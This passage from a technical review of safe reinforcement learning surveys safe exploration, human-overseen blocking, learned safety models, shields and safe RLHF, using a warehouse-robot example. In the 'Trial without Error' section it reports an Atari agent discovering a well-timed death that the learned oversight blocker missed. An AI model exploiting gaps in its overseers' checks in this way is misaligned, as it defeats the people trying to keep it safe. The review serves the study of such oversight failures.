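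Vignola and colleagues avoid a separate exploration phase. Their method samples $M$ possible versions of the dynamics and requires the policy to meet a slightly reduced budget in all of them. The policy must also visit enough uncertain situations for the agent to learn something new. If the highest-reward policy already visits enough of them, the agent uses it unchanged. Exploration stops once the agent can no longer learn enough from any safe policy.

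The proof needs enough samples for at least one to be close to reality:

$$M\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\big(1-e^{-m(B^2/2+\phi)}\big)}$$

where δ is the allowed probability that none is close, $m$ is the number of state variables, $B$ limits how far reality can differ from the initial model, and φ grows as the required match gets closer. With δ = 0.01, $B$ = 2 and φ = 1, a robot with four state variables needs about 750,000 samples. With 45 variables, as many as in the paper's own race-car test, it needs about $10^{59}$. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and found that far fewer were enough in practice. In the race-car test they used a small group of neural networks, and the car stayed within its cost limit in three runs. A version that used only the networks' average prediction had higher costs.

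### Learning only from safe behavior

Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, use a cautious policy to collect all the training data, so the agent doesn't try out its learned policy on the robot during training. The cautious policy $\pi_b$ has to be random enough to try a variety of safe actions, but it doesn't have to be good at the task. The method first learns Q-values, with a penalty for departing from $\pi_b$, and then derives a new policy from them. For a finite set of actions, this is

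$$\pi(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_b(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose the cautious policy takes a slow step 90% of the time, a quick step 10% of the time, and never jumps. If the quick step's Q-value is 3λ higher than the slow step's, the new policy takes the quick step 69% of the time. It still never jumps, however high the Q-value for jumping, because the new policy weights each action by its probability under the cautious policy, which is zero for jumping.

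Unlike SOOPER, this method can't try actions that the cautious policy never takes, but it needs neither a model of the dynamics nor a rule for switching policies. Its protection is weaker for continuous actions, because the Gaussian policies that Lim and colleagues use give nearly every action at least a tiny probability. They also acknowledge that keeping the cautious policy inside the safe region may be hard in some environments. Even if each action is safe in the states the cautious policy usually reaches, a new policy that takes the quick step seven times as often may reach states that the data never covered.

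### When the prior policy is unsafe

Suppose the warehouse robot's prior policy responds to danger by braking hard, which works on every simulated floor. But the real warehouse has a patch of oil beside the dock, and braking hard there makes the robot slide over the edge.

If SOOPER's model doesn't account for the oil, the pessimistic cost is too low, and even an early switch to the prior policy leads to hard braking and a fall. A few falls might correct the model, but the switching rule can then block the learned policy, because the rule tests each proposed action by assuming that the prior policy takes over afterwards. If the prior's predicted cost is over budget from the start and no single action can lower it enough, every proposed action fails the test. The prior policy then stays in control and keeps braking on the oil, even if the learned policy has found a safe way round.

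SAILR instead compares each action with the backup, so it lets the robot try alternatives when the backup is likely to fail anyway. But its safety bound starts from the backup's probability of failure, so it can't guarantee safety on the oil either.

A prior policy can fail badly on oil and still meet the budget when oil is rare. If 1% of episodes involve oil and the robot falls in half of them, the average is 0.005 falls per episode, half of a 0.01 budget. In a warehouse where 10% of episodes involve oil, the same policy averages 0.05 falls per episode, five times the budget.

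None of SOOPER's experiments starts with a prior policy that breaks the budget, so they do not show what happens in that case. The closest test adds random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1, although the prior policies were trained without any. SOOPER stayed within budget on every task, which the researchers attribute to sufficiently conservative priors. The real race car also differed from the simulator used to train its prior policy. These tests show that a cautious prior can tolerate some conditions that were not simulated.

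Wagener and colleagues came closer to testing a false safety assumption by giving SAILR a model of the point robot with half its real mass. At top speed, the model would predict a stopping distance of about 1 unit, when the robot needed about 2. With a cost that counted only boundary crossings, violations kept accumulating during training, and the learned policy became less safe and earned less reward. When the cost began to rise before the robot reached the boundary, the backup took over earlier, so there were far fewer violations. However, the robot in this test only needed to brake sooner, which might not help on the oil.

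## Learning what is dangerous from people

A person walking beside the warehouse robot would see the patch of oil and stop the robot before it braked. People recognise many dangers that a robot has never experienced, so a fear model or safety critic can learn from their judgement and need fewer crashes. But people are slow and expensive, and the worst dangers may be so rare that someone has to watch for months to see a few examples.

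### Blocking actions before they do harm

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, put a person between the agent and its environment. At each step the agent proposes an action, and the person either lets it through or replaces it with a safe one. The agent receives a penalty for every blocked proposal, so it can learn to avoid catastrophic actions without carrying them out. The system records each state and proposed action, and whether the person blocked it. A neural network learns from these records to imitate the person, then takes over the blocking permanently.

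The researchers tested this on three Atari games. Losing an Atari game does no real harm, so they chose one outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

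Two of the researchers acted as overseers. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game for 4.5 hours, and then the blocker took over for 12 to 24 hours at full speed. To avoid missing a catastrophe, the researchers made the blocker overcautious at first and relaxed it only enough for the agent to learn the game. Agents without any oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents that received the penalties but no blocking caused far fewer, but they never stopped causing them. In Pong, a comparison of four versions of the agent suggests that forgetting was the reason.

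A last-moment correction could prevent every catastrophe in these tests, so the overseer didn't need to be good at the game. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake can come hundreds of frames earlier. A robot already sliding on oil presents the same difficulty.

The Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers applied it to other agents, including one they had trained to seek out the forbidden zone. The Road Runner blocker was less reliable. An early version worked well for most of 16 million frames, but then the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. In this game, dying at the right moment lets the player repeat an easy level and score more points. The agent eventually found a well-timed death that the blocker missed, in a part of the screen that looked unlike the blocker's training examples. Good results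 early in training are therefore weak evidence that a blocker will keep working, because the agent's behavior changes and may come to exploit the blocker's mistakes.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the blocker's 20,000 training frames and trained it again. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still 100 deaths per million frames.

### Why a safer agent makes danger costlier to label

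Saunders and colleagues estimate how long a person has to watch with a simple formula:

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs for one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempted catastrophes that the blocker needs as examples. For Pong, the figures were

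$$0.8\text{ seconds}\times 166\times 120\approx 4.4\text{ hours}$$

The ratio of 166 was low because a beginner blunders towards the forbidden zone all the time. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, the ratio rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, the person would have needed

$$0.8\text{ seconds}\times 100{,}000\times 120\approx 110\text{ days}$$

of continuous watching, or about 333 eight-hour shifts. The forbidden zone is no harder to recognise than before, and the blocker still needs 120 examples. The person just has to wait much longer for each one.

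People have to watch a safer agent for longer to label the same number of dangerous actions. A cautious prior policy or a faster learning algorithm reduces the number of catastrophes the agent attempts, which protects the robot but leaves the blocker short of examples to learn from. The designer may still need the blocker, since an agent that attempts a catastrophe once in 100,000 frames attempts about 1,000 of them in 100 million frames.

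Labelling also takes longer when a danger is hard to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms, an agent might take 100 million frames to find all the rooms with ledges it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing the agent would take at least a year, and conclude that their method would not scale to such games.

One proposed remedy is an agent that seeks out catastrophes while a person blocks them. If the Pong agent attempted one every ten frames, collecting 120 examples would take 16 minutes. In the physical world, though, this would mean steering a robot towards the edge of a dock 120 times and relying on someone to stop it every time. Searching for catastrophes in a learned model of the world would be safer, because failures there cause no physical damage.

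### Judging imagined behavior

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, a method for learning from people which behavior is unsafe. The agent first learns a model of its environment from recorded data and uses it to generate imagined sequences of behavior. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and a reward model learns to predict the labels. This process repeats until the person is satisfied with the reward model. The agent acts in the real environment only after that, using both models to plan.

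ReQueST generates four kinds of sequence:

- Sequences with the highest predicted reward, which expose bad behavior that the reward model mistakes for good.
- Sequences with the lowest predicted reward, which supply examples of danger.
- Sequences on which several copies of the reward model disagree.
- Sequences unlike anything the person has labelled so far.

To generate a sequence τ, the method maximises

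$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ scores the sequence on one of these four aims, $p(\tau)$ is its probability under the learned model, and λ sets how realistic it has to be. With a low λ, the method can ask about situations the agent would hardly ever reach, but the person may not be able to make sense of them.

The low-reward sequences avoid the labelling problem in Pong, because the method can generate as many dangerous examples as it needs, no matter how carefully the real agent behaves. In a car-racing game, leaving these sequences out hurt performance more than leaving out any other kind.

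The clearest safety result comes from a two-dimensional navigation task. During training the agent started far from a trap, but in the test it started nearby and had to go round it. Methods that collected feedback only on states the agent had visited rarely encountered the trap. They detected none of the unsafe states, and their agents got caught in 75% of the tests. ReQueST detected every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

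Those were close to ideal conditions. Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics model for this task by hand, each question could place the agent anywhere on the map, and a program that knew the right answers answered in place of a person. When the test began from the same place as training, ReQueST did no better than the other methods. A robot would usually have to learn its model from data, and collecting that data by random exploration could cause crashes. Reddy and colleagues suggest using safe demonstrations instead, or reusing one model for many tasks so that there are fewer crashes per task.

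### ReQueST with real people

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried training an agent with safe demonstrations. The agent had to collect three apples in a simulated 3D arena, one of them behind a gate, without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena while trying not to fall. A neural network learned from these 160 hours to predict what the agent would see after each action. Contractors then spent another ten hours judging 700 clips generated with this network. For each clip, they drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment, with the lowest score whenever it got too close to the edge.

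R2D2, a standard reinforcement-learning agent, fell more than 900 times even in its best case before it learned to stay on the arena. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, depending on the size of the arena, all caused by contractors' mistakes while exploring. The researchers then removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the process. The resulting agent was about as safe, probably because people had marked the area near the edge as bad, so the agent could learn to avoid it without a model of falling.

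The safer agent was worse at its task. It ate two of the three apples on average, while R2D2 ate all three and a random agent ate one.

In another version of the task, R2D2's reward depended on the distance between two blocks, and touching either block counted as unsafe. R2D2 pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high until the end of the episode, and collected hardly any apples. ReQueST, which took its rewards from human judgements, was the only method that could do the task, though it often bumped into the blocks in the smaller arenas.

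The count of training falls excludes any that happened while Rahtz and colleagues were choosing settings for the reward model. They did this by running agents in the actual arena and seeing which did best, and they acknowledge that nobody could do this where failures matter. ReQueST also works best when there is some warning of danger. A robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor is safe until it lets go, so a person has no equivalent of "too close to the edge" to mark. One small arena took 170 hours of work, which suggests the method would be hard to use in more complicated places, especially if only a few experts can explore them safely.

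### Knowing when to ask

In all these methods, people have to give their time whether or not the agent needs it. Saunders and colleagues suggest letting the overseer rest while the agent is somewhere familiar, but point out that the rule for calling the overseer back must never miss a new danger. Recent theory examines when such a rule can exist.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do at any step. Let $\mu_t(x,y)$ be the probability that action $y$ avoids a catastrophe in situation $x$ at step $t$. The probability of getting through all $T$ steps is the product of these terms, and the agent's regret is how far it falls short of the mentor:

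$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. The aim is for the expected regret and the share of steps with a question both to approach zero as $T$ grows. The agent never observes $\mu$, so everything it learns about danger comes from the mentor's answers.

Without a mentor, the agent would have no way to tell a safe untried action from a disastrous one. Even with a mentor, it has to apply each answer to situations it hasn't asked about, so the theory makes an assumption called local generalisation:

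$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

Following advice that the mentor gave for a similar situation raises the risk by at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations. If $L$ is 0.1 per metre, advice given for a position ten centimetres away adds at most one percentage point. At the edge of the dock, where a difference of one centimetre can determine whether the robot falls, $L$ has to be at least 100 per metre, so advice given for a position one millimetre away could add ten percentage points.

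This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps with a question goes to zero, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor never would. Their proof uses many small regions that each have their own safe action. Suppose there are 10,000 regions, and the wrong action carries an average risk of just 0.000025. An agent that has asked about only a few regions must guess in the rest, and is wrong half the time. Over a million steps, its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about

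$$e^{-1{,}000{,}000\times 0.5\times 0.000025}=e^{-12.5}$$

or four in a million.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. It asks the mentor questions at random times and learns to predict the answers, which limits how many mistakes it makes. Before acting on a prediction, it checks whether the mentor has recommended the same action in a similar enough situation, and asks for help if not. This check limits how much risk each mistake adds.

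Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to an agent that must also earn reward, in an environment with irreversible actions and no resets. They prove that its average reward per step can approach the mentor's while its questions become ever rarer. Along the way they derive limits on the total extra risk, compared with the mentor, and on the share of steps with a question. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, both limits shrink in proportion to

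$$T^{-1/(2n+2)}$$

where $n$ is the number of variables that describe the situation. With two variables, this factor falls to a tenth after a million steps. With ten variables, it takes $10^{22}$ steps, which at one step per second is far longer than the age of the universe. These are worst-case limits and a real agent might need far fewer questions, but as a guarantee they offer little to a robot with even ten joints.

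The agent also fails to learn about dangers the mentor misses. If the mentor doesn't notice the oil, the robot learns to brake on it. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if there isn't one. The similarity check can fail too. A thin film of oil may look just like dry concrete on the robot's cameras, in which case the robot won't ask the mentor for help.

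### Fewer interventions on real robots

Other researchers keep a person at the controls but try to learn more from each intervention. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, do without a reward function altogether. A person watches the robot and takes over when it is about to do something wrong. The method then adjusts a Q-network to reduce

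$$\big(Q(s,a_h)-1\big)^2+\big(Q(s,a_r)+1\big)^2$$

where $a_h$ is the person's action and $a_r$ is the robot's action that the person overruled. This pushes the value of the person's action towards 1 and the value of the rejected action towards −1, so the robot doesn't have to crash to learn that the action was bad. Ordinary Q-learning updates, with every reward set to zero, spread these values to other steps. The policy also learns to copy the person directly.

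With this method, a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot learned from scratch to avoid collisions and follow a person within 15 minutes. At five decisions a second, 15 minutes is only 4,500 steps. A danger that occurs once in 100,000 steps would have about a 4% chance of appearing during training, so the person teaching the robot would probably never get to demonstrate the right response.

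*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) automates most of the interventions. A scheduler can give control of a robot arm to the policy being trained, to a controller that steers the arm back towards a demonstrated path, or to a program that builds up the task from simple movements. The scheduler learns which option works best in each situation and receives a small penalty for using the controller or the program. At regular intervals, it leaves the policy unaided for a while to measure how much the policy has improved.

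The researchers tested this on five real tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel. People controlled 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL, an earlier method that relies on a human operator for corrections. The average success rate was 89.67%, compared with 83.67% for HIL-SERL. In a task that involved moving a ring, the learning policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as the policy improved.

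The arm still needed help on 56.04% of the steps, counting both automatic and human interventions, which is slightly more than the share people had controlled under HIL-SERL. The success rate fell to zero in both tasks that the researchers tested without the program, so the program was supplying much of the knowledge that an operator would otherwise have provided.

Lin and colleagues measured success and human control but did not count collisions or damage, so their results are evidence of less work for people but not of fewer catastrophes. A person could still override the arm, and did so mostly early on, when the policy was more likely to get into unsafe states. The 0.77% covers only the steps that a person controlled and leaves out any time someone spent watching the arm, ready to take over.

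## Inferring danger from assumptions about the environment

Suppose the warehouse robot is on its own and comes to two closed doors that look the same. One leads to a shorter route and the other opens onto an empty lift shaft, but the robot has no information about which is which. The shaft could be behind either door, and the robot's experience so far would be identical in both cases. Any rule that makes it open a particular door would therefore destroy it in one of them. If it opens neither, it survives but never finds the shorter route. Having opened a thousand other doors safely doesn't help unless the robot assumes that doors tend to be alike.

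### Why a thorough explorer eventually breaks

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more general result. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer program could describe, its expected future reward gets ever closer to the best it could achieve from its current position. This is a low standard, because a robot at the bottom of the lift shaft can meet it by doing as well as is possible from there. Even so, they show that such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to get itself destroyed. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent that can no longer reach any destructive outcome has lost most of its abilities.

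The proof starts by supposing that the agent opens a certain door $n$ times and never again. Some computable environment is consistent with everything the agent has seen, but gives the maximum reward forever if the agent opens the door once more. The agent would miss this reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to try everything infinitely often, as long as the opportunities recur. If each try carries at least some fixed risk of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving them all shrinks to zero. On the warehouse shortcut, the chance of surviving a million tries is about 0.00005.

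The theorem assumes that the real environment never offers near-maximal reward forever, and it gives no estimate of how soon the disaster comes. An agent can escape its conclusion by giving up the guarantee of eventual optimality in every environment. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent that tries a doubtful action early and later stops, because its past failures make another attempt seem not worth the risk. They also propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, as in the work on asking for help.

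Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Cohen and colleagues object that an algorithm built on this assumption may fail catastrophically when the assumption is false, because it ignores the possibility of permanent damage. An agent that has to survive therefore needs a different assumption.

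### From one safe point to a safe region

The most common assumption is that danger changes gradually. Suppose part of the warehouse floor is uneven. At one tested spot the robot can tilt another 5 degrees before it falls, and the designer knows that this margin changes by at most 2 degrees per metre. At a distance of $d$ metres, the margin is at least $5-2d$, so every spot within 2.5 metres is safe, including spots where the robot has never stood. If the robot walks 2 metres and measures a margin of 4 degrees there, it can also treat every spot within 2 metres of its new position as safe.

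The 2 in this example is a *Lipschitz constant*, usually written $L$. If the true value is 4, the margin at 2.5 metres could be −5 degrees, and the robot could fall on a spot it had classed as safe. Only the first 1.25 metres would be guaranteed safe. Setting $L$ too high is safe but slows exploration. With $L = 10$, the robot could add only half a metre. The assumption fails where danger begins abruptly, which is also a problem for SOOPER at the dock edge. The designer then needs a measure that changes gradually, such as the distance to the edge.

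Real measurements are noisy, so the robot uses a lower confidence bound $l(s')$ in place of the measured margin at $s'$. If $h$ is the smallest acceptable margin, the next safe set is

$$S_{\text{new}}=\{\,s:\ l(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge h\ \text{ for some } s'\in S_{\text{old}}\,\}$$

SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses this kind of reasoning to search for a system's best settings without testing an unsafe one. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) applied it to the controller of a four-rotor drone in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*. The search starts from settings known to perform above a minimum level, and a Gaussian process predicts how well other settings would do. At each step, SafeOpt considers the safe candidates that might beat the best result so far or show that more settings are safe, and tests the one whose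 performance is most uncertain.

SafeOpt can use many tests to map the edge of the safe region even when the best setting lies well inside it. To avoid this, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, let an ordinary optimiser suggest what to try and investigate safety only when a suggestion is not yet known to be safe. Their method still needs a safe starting point, because otherwise the agent may fail at its first step. It also needs a limit on how sharply safety can change, because otherwise the agent can learn whether a choice is safe only by trying it.

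### Safe places with no way back

A drone can switch from one controller setting to any other, but a robot has to walk to the next spot and may not be able to walk back. For example, it could be safe at the bottom of a ramp but stuck there because the ramp is too steep to climb.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety as being able to get home. Suppose someone recalls the robot at a random time $T$. Its exploration policy $\pi_o$ is safe at level δ if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

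$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_o}\big[\Pr(\text{reach home from } s_T \text{ using } \pi_r)\big]\ \ge\ \delta$$

where β is the robot's belief about what the environment might be like. The same return policy has to serve for every environment the robot considers possible. Imagine a one-way gate into a yard with two exits, one leading home and the other to a trap. If each exit is equally likely to be the right one, a way home certainly exists, but the robot has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

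Checking whether any policy meets this definition is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is quick to check, though in one example it doubled the estimated probability of failure. They tested it on a simulated rover that explored two square kilometres of Martian terrain for 15,000 steps. Without any safety requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and reduced the uncertainty of its map by 3,214 units. Requiring a 98% chance of return increased the reduction to 7,680 units, and requiring 70% increased it to 35,975. Both requirements therefore helped the rover explore, but the stricter one helped less. The 98% depends on the belief β, which came from satellite height data. If the real danger were soft sand, which β doesn't include, the true chance of return could be far lower.

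Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combine the two ideas. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, lets the agent add a state to its safe set only if the state passes three tests:

- The smoothness rule shows that it is safe.
- The agent can reach it in one step from the current safe set.
- The agent can get back from it by a path that is safe all the way.

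The agent then picks the most uncertain state that could enlarge the set, takes the shortest safe path there and makes a measurement. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually finds everything it could safely reach, to within a chosen accuracy. The designer must know exactly where each action leads, so the agent only has to learn how safe each state is. The designer also needs a safe starting set, the constant $L$ and a limit $B$ on how irregular the safety function is. If $B$ is too low, the confidence bounds are too narrow and an unsafe state can pass the first test.

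On a map of Mars measuring 120 by 70 metres, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach without attempting an unsafe slope. A version that ignored the way back got stuck, and one that ignored the slopes tried to cross the rim of a crater. But the experiment didn't use the theorem's confidence bounds, which extend $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations either side of the prediction, where

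$$\beta_t=2B+300\,\gamma_t\ln^3(t/\delta)$$

and $\gamma_t$ measures how much $t$ observations can reveal. With δ = 0.05 and $\gamma_t$ = 1, that is about 90 standard deviations at the very first measurement. The researchers set β to 2, or 1.4 standard deviations, and a true value would fall below such a range about 8% of the time even if the model were right. They partly made up for this by limiting the rover to slopes of 25 degrees when it could climb 30. The clean result is encouraging, but it came from settings that the theorem doesn't cover.

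### A faster way to grow the safe set

Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulate, which also limited ALOQ. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, September 2026) replaced the Gaussian process with a local average. Its algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, estimates the safety of each cell on a map from measurements within a distance λ. A new measurement changes only the running totals of nearby cells, so an update takes the same time however long the robot has been exploring.

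The error of each estimate is at most

$$L\lambda+\text{a noise term that shrinks with more data}$$

The first part, which more data cannot remove, allows for the difference between a cell and its neighbours. With these bounds, Murali and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state. They also prove that exploration ends after a limited number of steps and that the final policy is close to the best safe one. The guarantee about the final policy is loose. At the settings in their experiments ($L$ = 0.08, λ = 1 and γ = 0.99), it allows a loss of more than 16 points. The highest possible total is 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

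The paper compares the algorithm with SNO-MDP, an earlier method based on Gaussian processes. On Martian terrain, the new algorithm explored with 0.79 seconds of computing time and no safety violations, while SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. The new algorithm's final policy also earned more reward. The paper reports 1,979 certified safe states for the new algorithm and 674 for SNO-MDP, but the map is a 40-by-40 grid with 1,600 cells, so those counts are hard to interpret. The new algorithm also needs more measurements, and a robot that has to walk to each location could lose more time taking them than it saves on computing.

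It still requires a known map of where each action leads, a safe starting set and the true $L$. An $L$ that is too low makes the error bounds too narrow and extends the safe set too far from each measurement. Murali and colleagues used 0.08 for both a randomly generated grid and the Martian terrain, which suggests they chose the value rather than measured it.

### Correcting each action

Safe sets are harder to compute for a machine that moves continuously. One approach from control theory is to find a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that keeps falling while the controller works, so that the machine cannot leave a certain region. Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues used Lyapunov functions in 2017 to guarantee safe exploration. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues point out in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) that this approach requires knowledge of the particular system.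 They propose a *safety layer*, which learns from recorded data and makes the smallest change to each action that should keep the machine within its limits.

Let $c(s)$ be a measured safety signal, such as the robot's tilt, and $C$ its limit. A small neural network learns how sensitive the signal is to each part of the action, which gives a linear prediction for the next step:

$$c(s')\approx c(s)+g(s)^{\top}a$$

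If the policy proposes action $\mu(s)$, the safety layer carries out

$$a^*=\mu(s)-\lambda\,g(s),\qquad \lambda=\max\left(0,\ \frac{c(s)+g(s)^{\top}\mu(s)-C}{g(s)^{\top}g(s)}\right)$$

Suppose the robot's tilt is 8 degrees and the limit is 10. It proposes the action (1.5, 1), where the numbers are forward acceleration and turning, and the sensitivities are (2, 1). The predicted tilt is 8 + 3 + 1 = 12 degrees, 2 over the limit, so λ = 2/5 = 0.4 and the corrected action is (0.7, 0.6), which brings the predicted tilt down to 10. With several limits, the layer applies the correction with the largest λ, which is correct as long as at most one limit is active at a time.

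The designer needs an accurate $g$ beforehand. If a polished floor doubles both sensitivities, the corrected action takes the tilt to 12 degrees. The layer also predicts only one step ahead, so it cannot stop a robot whose momentum will carry it over the limit two steps later. Dalal and colleagues therefore set the limits a little inside the real boundaries to leave room for braking.

The safety layer was tested in four simulated tasks, where a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without hitting the boundaries. Agents with the safety layer had no violations over ten runs each, while agents that received penalties near the boundaries had many. These totals cover only test episodes run during training. They exclude the training episodes themselves and the 1,000 episodes of random actions used to train $g$ for each task, which ended whenever the agent crossed a boundary. Training $g$ on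 episodes that repeated a single random action made it more accurate but made the safety layer less effective, probably because the agent saw less variety.

### Shields built from a model

A *logical shield* is a blocker that a computer derives from a rule and a model. The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "the robot never goes over the edge". The designer also supplies the model, which describes how the relevant parts of the world behave and can omit parcels and rewards. The computer works backwards from the forbidden states to find every state from which the robot can still obey the rule, and the shield blocks any action that would take the robot out of this set.

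Suppose the floor is divided into cells and braking reduces the robot's speed by one cell per step. From a speed of three, the robot covers two more cells, then one, and then stops. The shield therefore blocks that speed when fewer than three cells of floor remain ahead, even if the robot has never fallen. But if oil doubles the stopping distance to six cells, the shield will still allow a speed of three with only three cells left, and the robot will go over the edge.

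Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, try to build a shield without being given the dynamics. They look for a set of states Ω in which the robot can stay for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. If $p_j(s)$ is the best chance of staying inside from step $j$ onwards, then $p_N(s)=1$ for every state in Ω, and

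$$p_j(s)=\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[p_{j+1}(s')\mid s,a\big]$$

with $p_j(s)=0$ outside Ω. The method estimates these averages from recorded steps and lowers each one to allow for error. In place of a full model, the designer supplies a list of features from which the probability of every outcome can be calculated as a weighted sum, along with an initial safe set. If the features leave out something that matters, such as oil, the error allowance no longer covers the truth.

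The proof also applies only to a set chosen in advance, and it requires fresh data for each step of the calculation. Hashimoto and colleagues say that a shield that keeps updating from the same data is a practical procedure without that guarantee. Even a valid guarantee covers only $N$ steps at a time, so the risk can add up over a long run, as it did with the series of quick turns.

### Staying within limits while learning from human judgements

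Language models learn from people's judgements of their responses, and they may produce harmful responses during training. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (November 2026), Chen, Huang and colleagues set out to keep every version of the model during training within its limits. Lagrangian methods don't do this because they raise the penalty only after a violation.

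The new method, ZO-LBPG, maximises

$$V_{\text{helpful}}(\theta)+\eta\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln\big(\text{margin}_i(\theta)\big)$$

where θ stands for the policy's parameters and each margin is the amount by which average harmlessness exceeds a required minimum. The logarithm falls without limit as a margin approaches zero, so it pushes the policy away from the boundary. To find out which way to move, the method also has to run slightly altered policies, and these must be safe too. It estimates the margins from yes-or-no judgements, uses the low end of each estimate, and keeps every update small enough that no margin loses more than half its value.

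Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, all these policies stay within the limits and the final one is close to the best possible. The proof assumes a safe starting policy, a known formula linking people's answers to the true level of harm, and a known bound on how sharply the margins can change with θ. If people overlook a kind of harm, the estimated margin is too high. If the margins change more sharply than assumed, one update can take the policy outside the limits. The limits also apply to averages, so a policy that meets them may still occasionally give a very harmful response.

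In a small artificial environment with three limits, none of the safer method's policies broke a limit in ten runs, while a Lagrangian-style method was over a limit about two-thirds of the time. The safer method finished 0.58 short of the best possible reward of 5.31 when the judgements were fairly reliable, and the other method 0.08 short. These results do not test the theorem, because the altered policies differed from the current one by at least 0.05, and the theorem would allow a difference of no more than about 0.0000005 at the steepness measured in the experiment. The researchers also set one of the smoothness limits from measurements made along the training runs, which a designer could not do before the first run.

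They then trained eight parameters of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model. Helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74 with ZO-LBPG. The other method reached 2.94 but was over the limit in 43.5% of its updates. ZO-LBPG's smallest measured margin was 0.025, with a standard error of about 0.05, so a slight violation is possible. A program simulated all the human judgements, roughly 157 million per run, which would take a person about five years without a break at one judgement per second.

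## What the crash rate of a greedy policy measures

To check whether training has produced a safe policy, researchers usually stop learning updates, switch off exploration and count failures over a set of test episodes. This gives the crash rate of a greedy policy. This rate can be zero even if the agent crashed throughout training or would start crashing again as soon as learning resumed.

### Why researchers switch off exploration

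Researchers have to test a policy by running it in an environment, rather than scoring it on a fixed set of examples as they can with an image classifier, because the policy's actions affect which states come next. *A Study of Continual Learning Methods for Q-Learning* (2022) runs its tests with the learning rate at zero and exploration suppressed, so that the policy stays the same throughout.

Few people want random actions in a finished product. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that randomly changes lanes. *Greedy Actor-Critic* (2018) tests its agents at regular intervals for ten episodes without exploration because Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning that it learns the values of the greedy policy from data that another policy collected. A test with exploration would partly measure the random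 actions instead of what the agent had learned.

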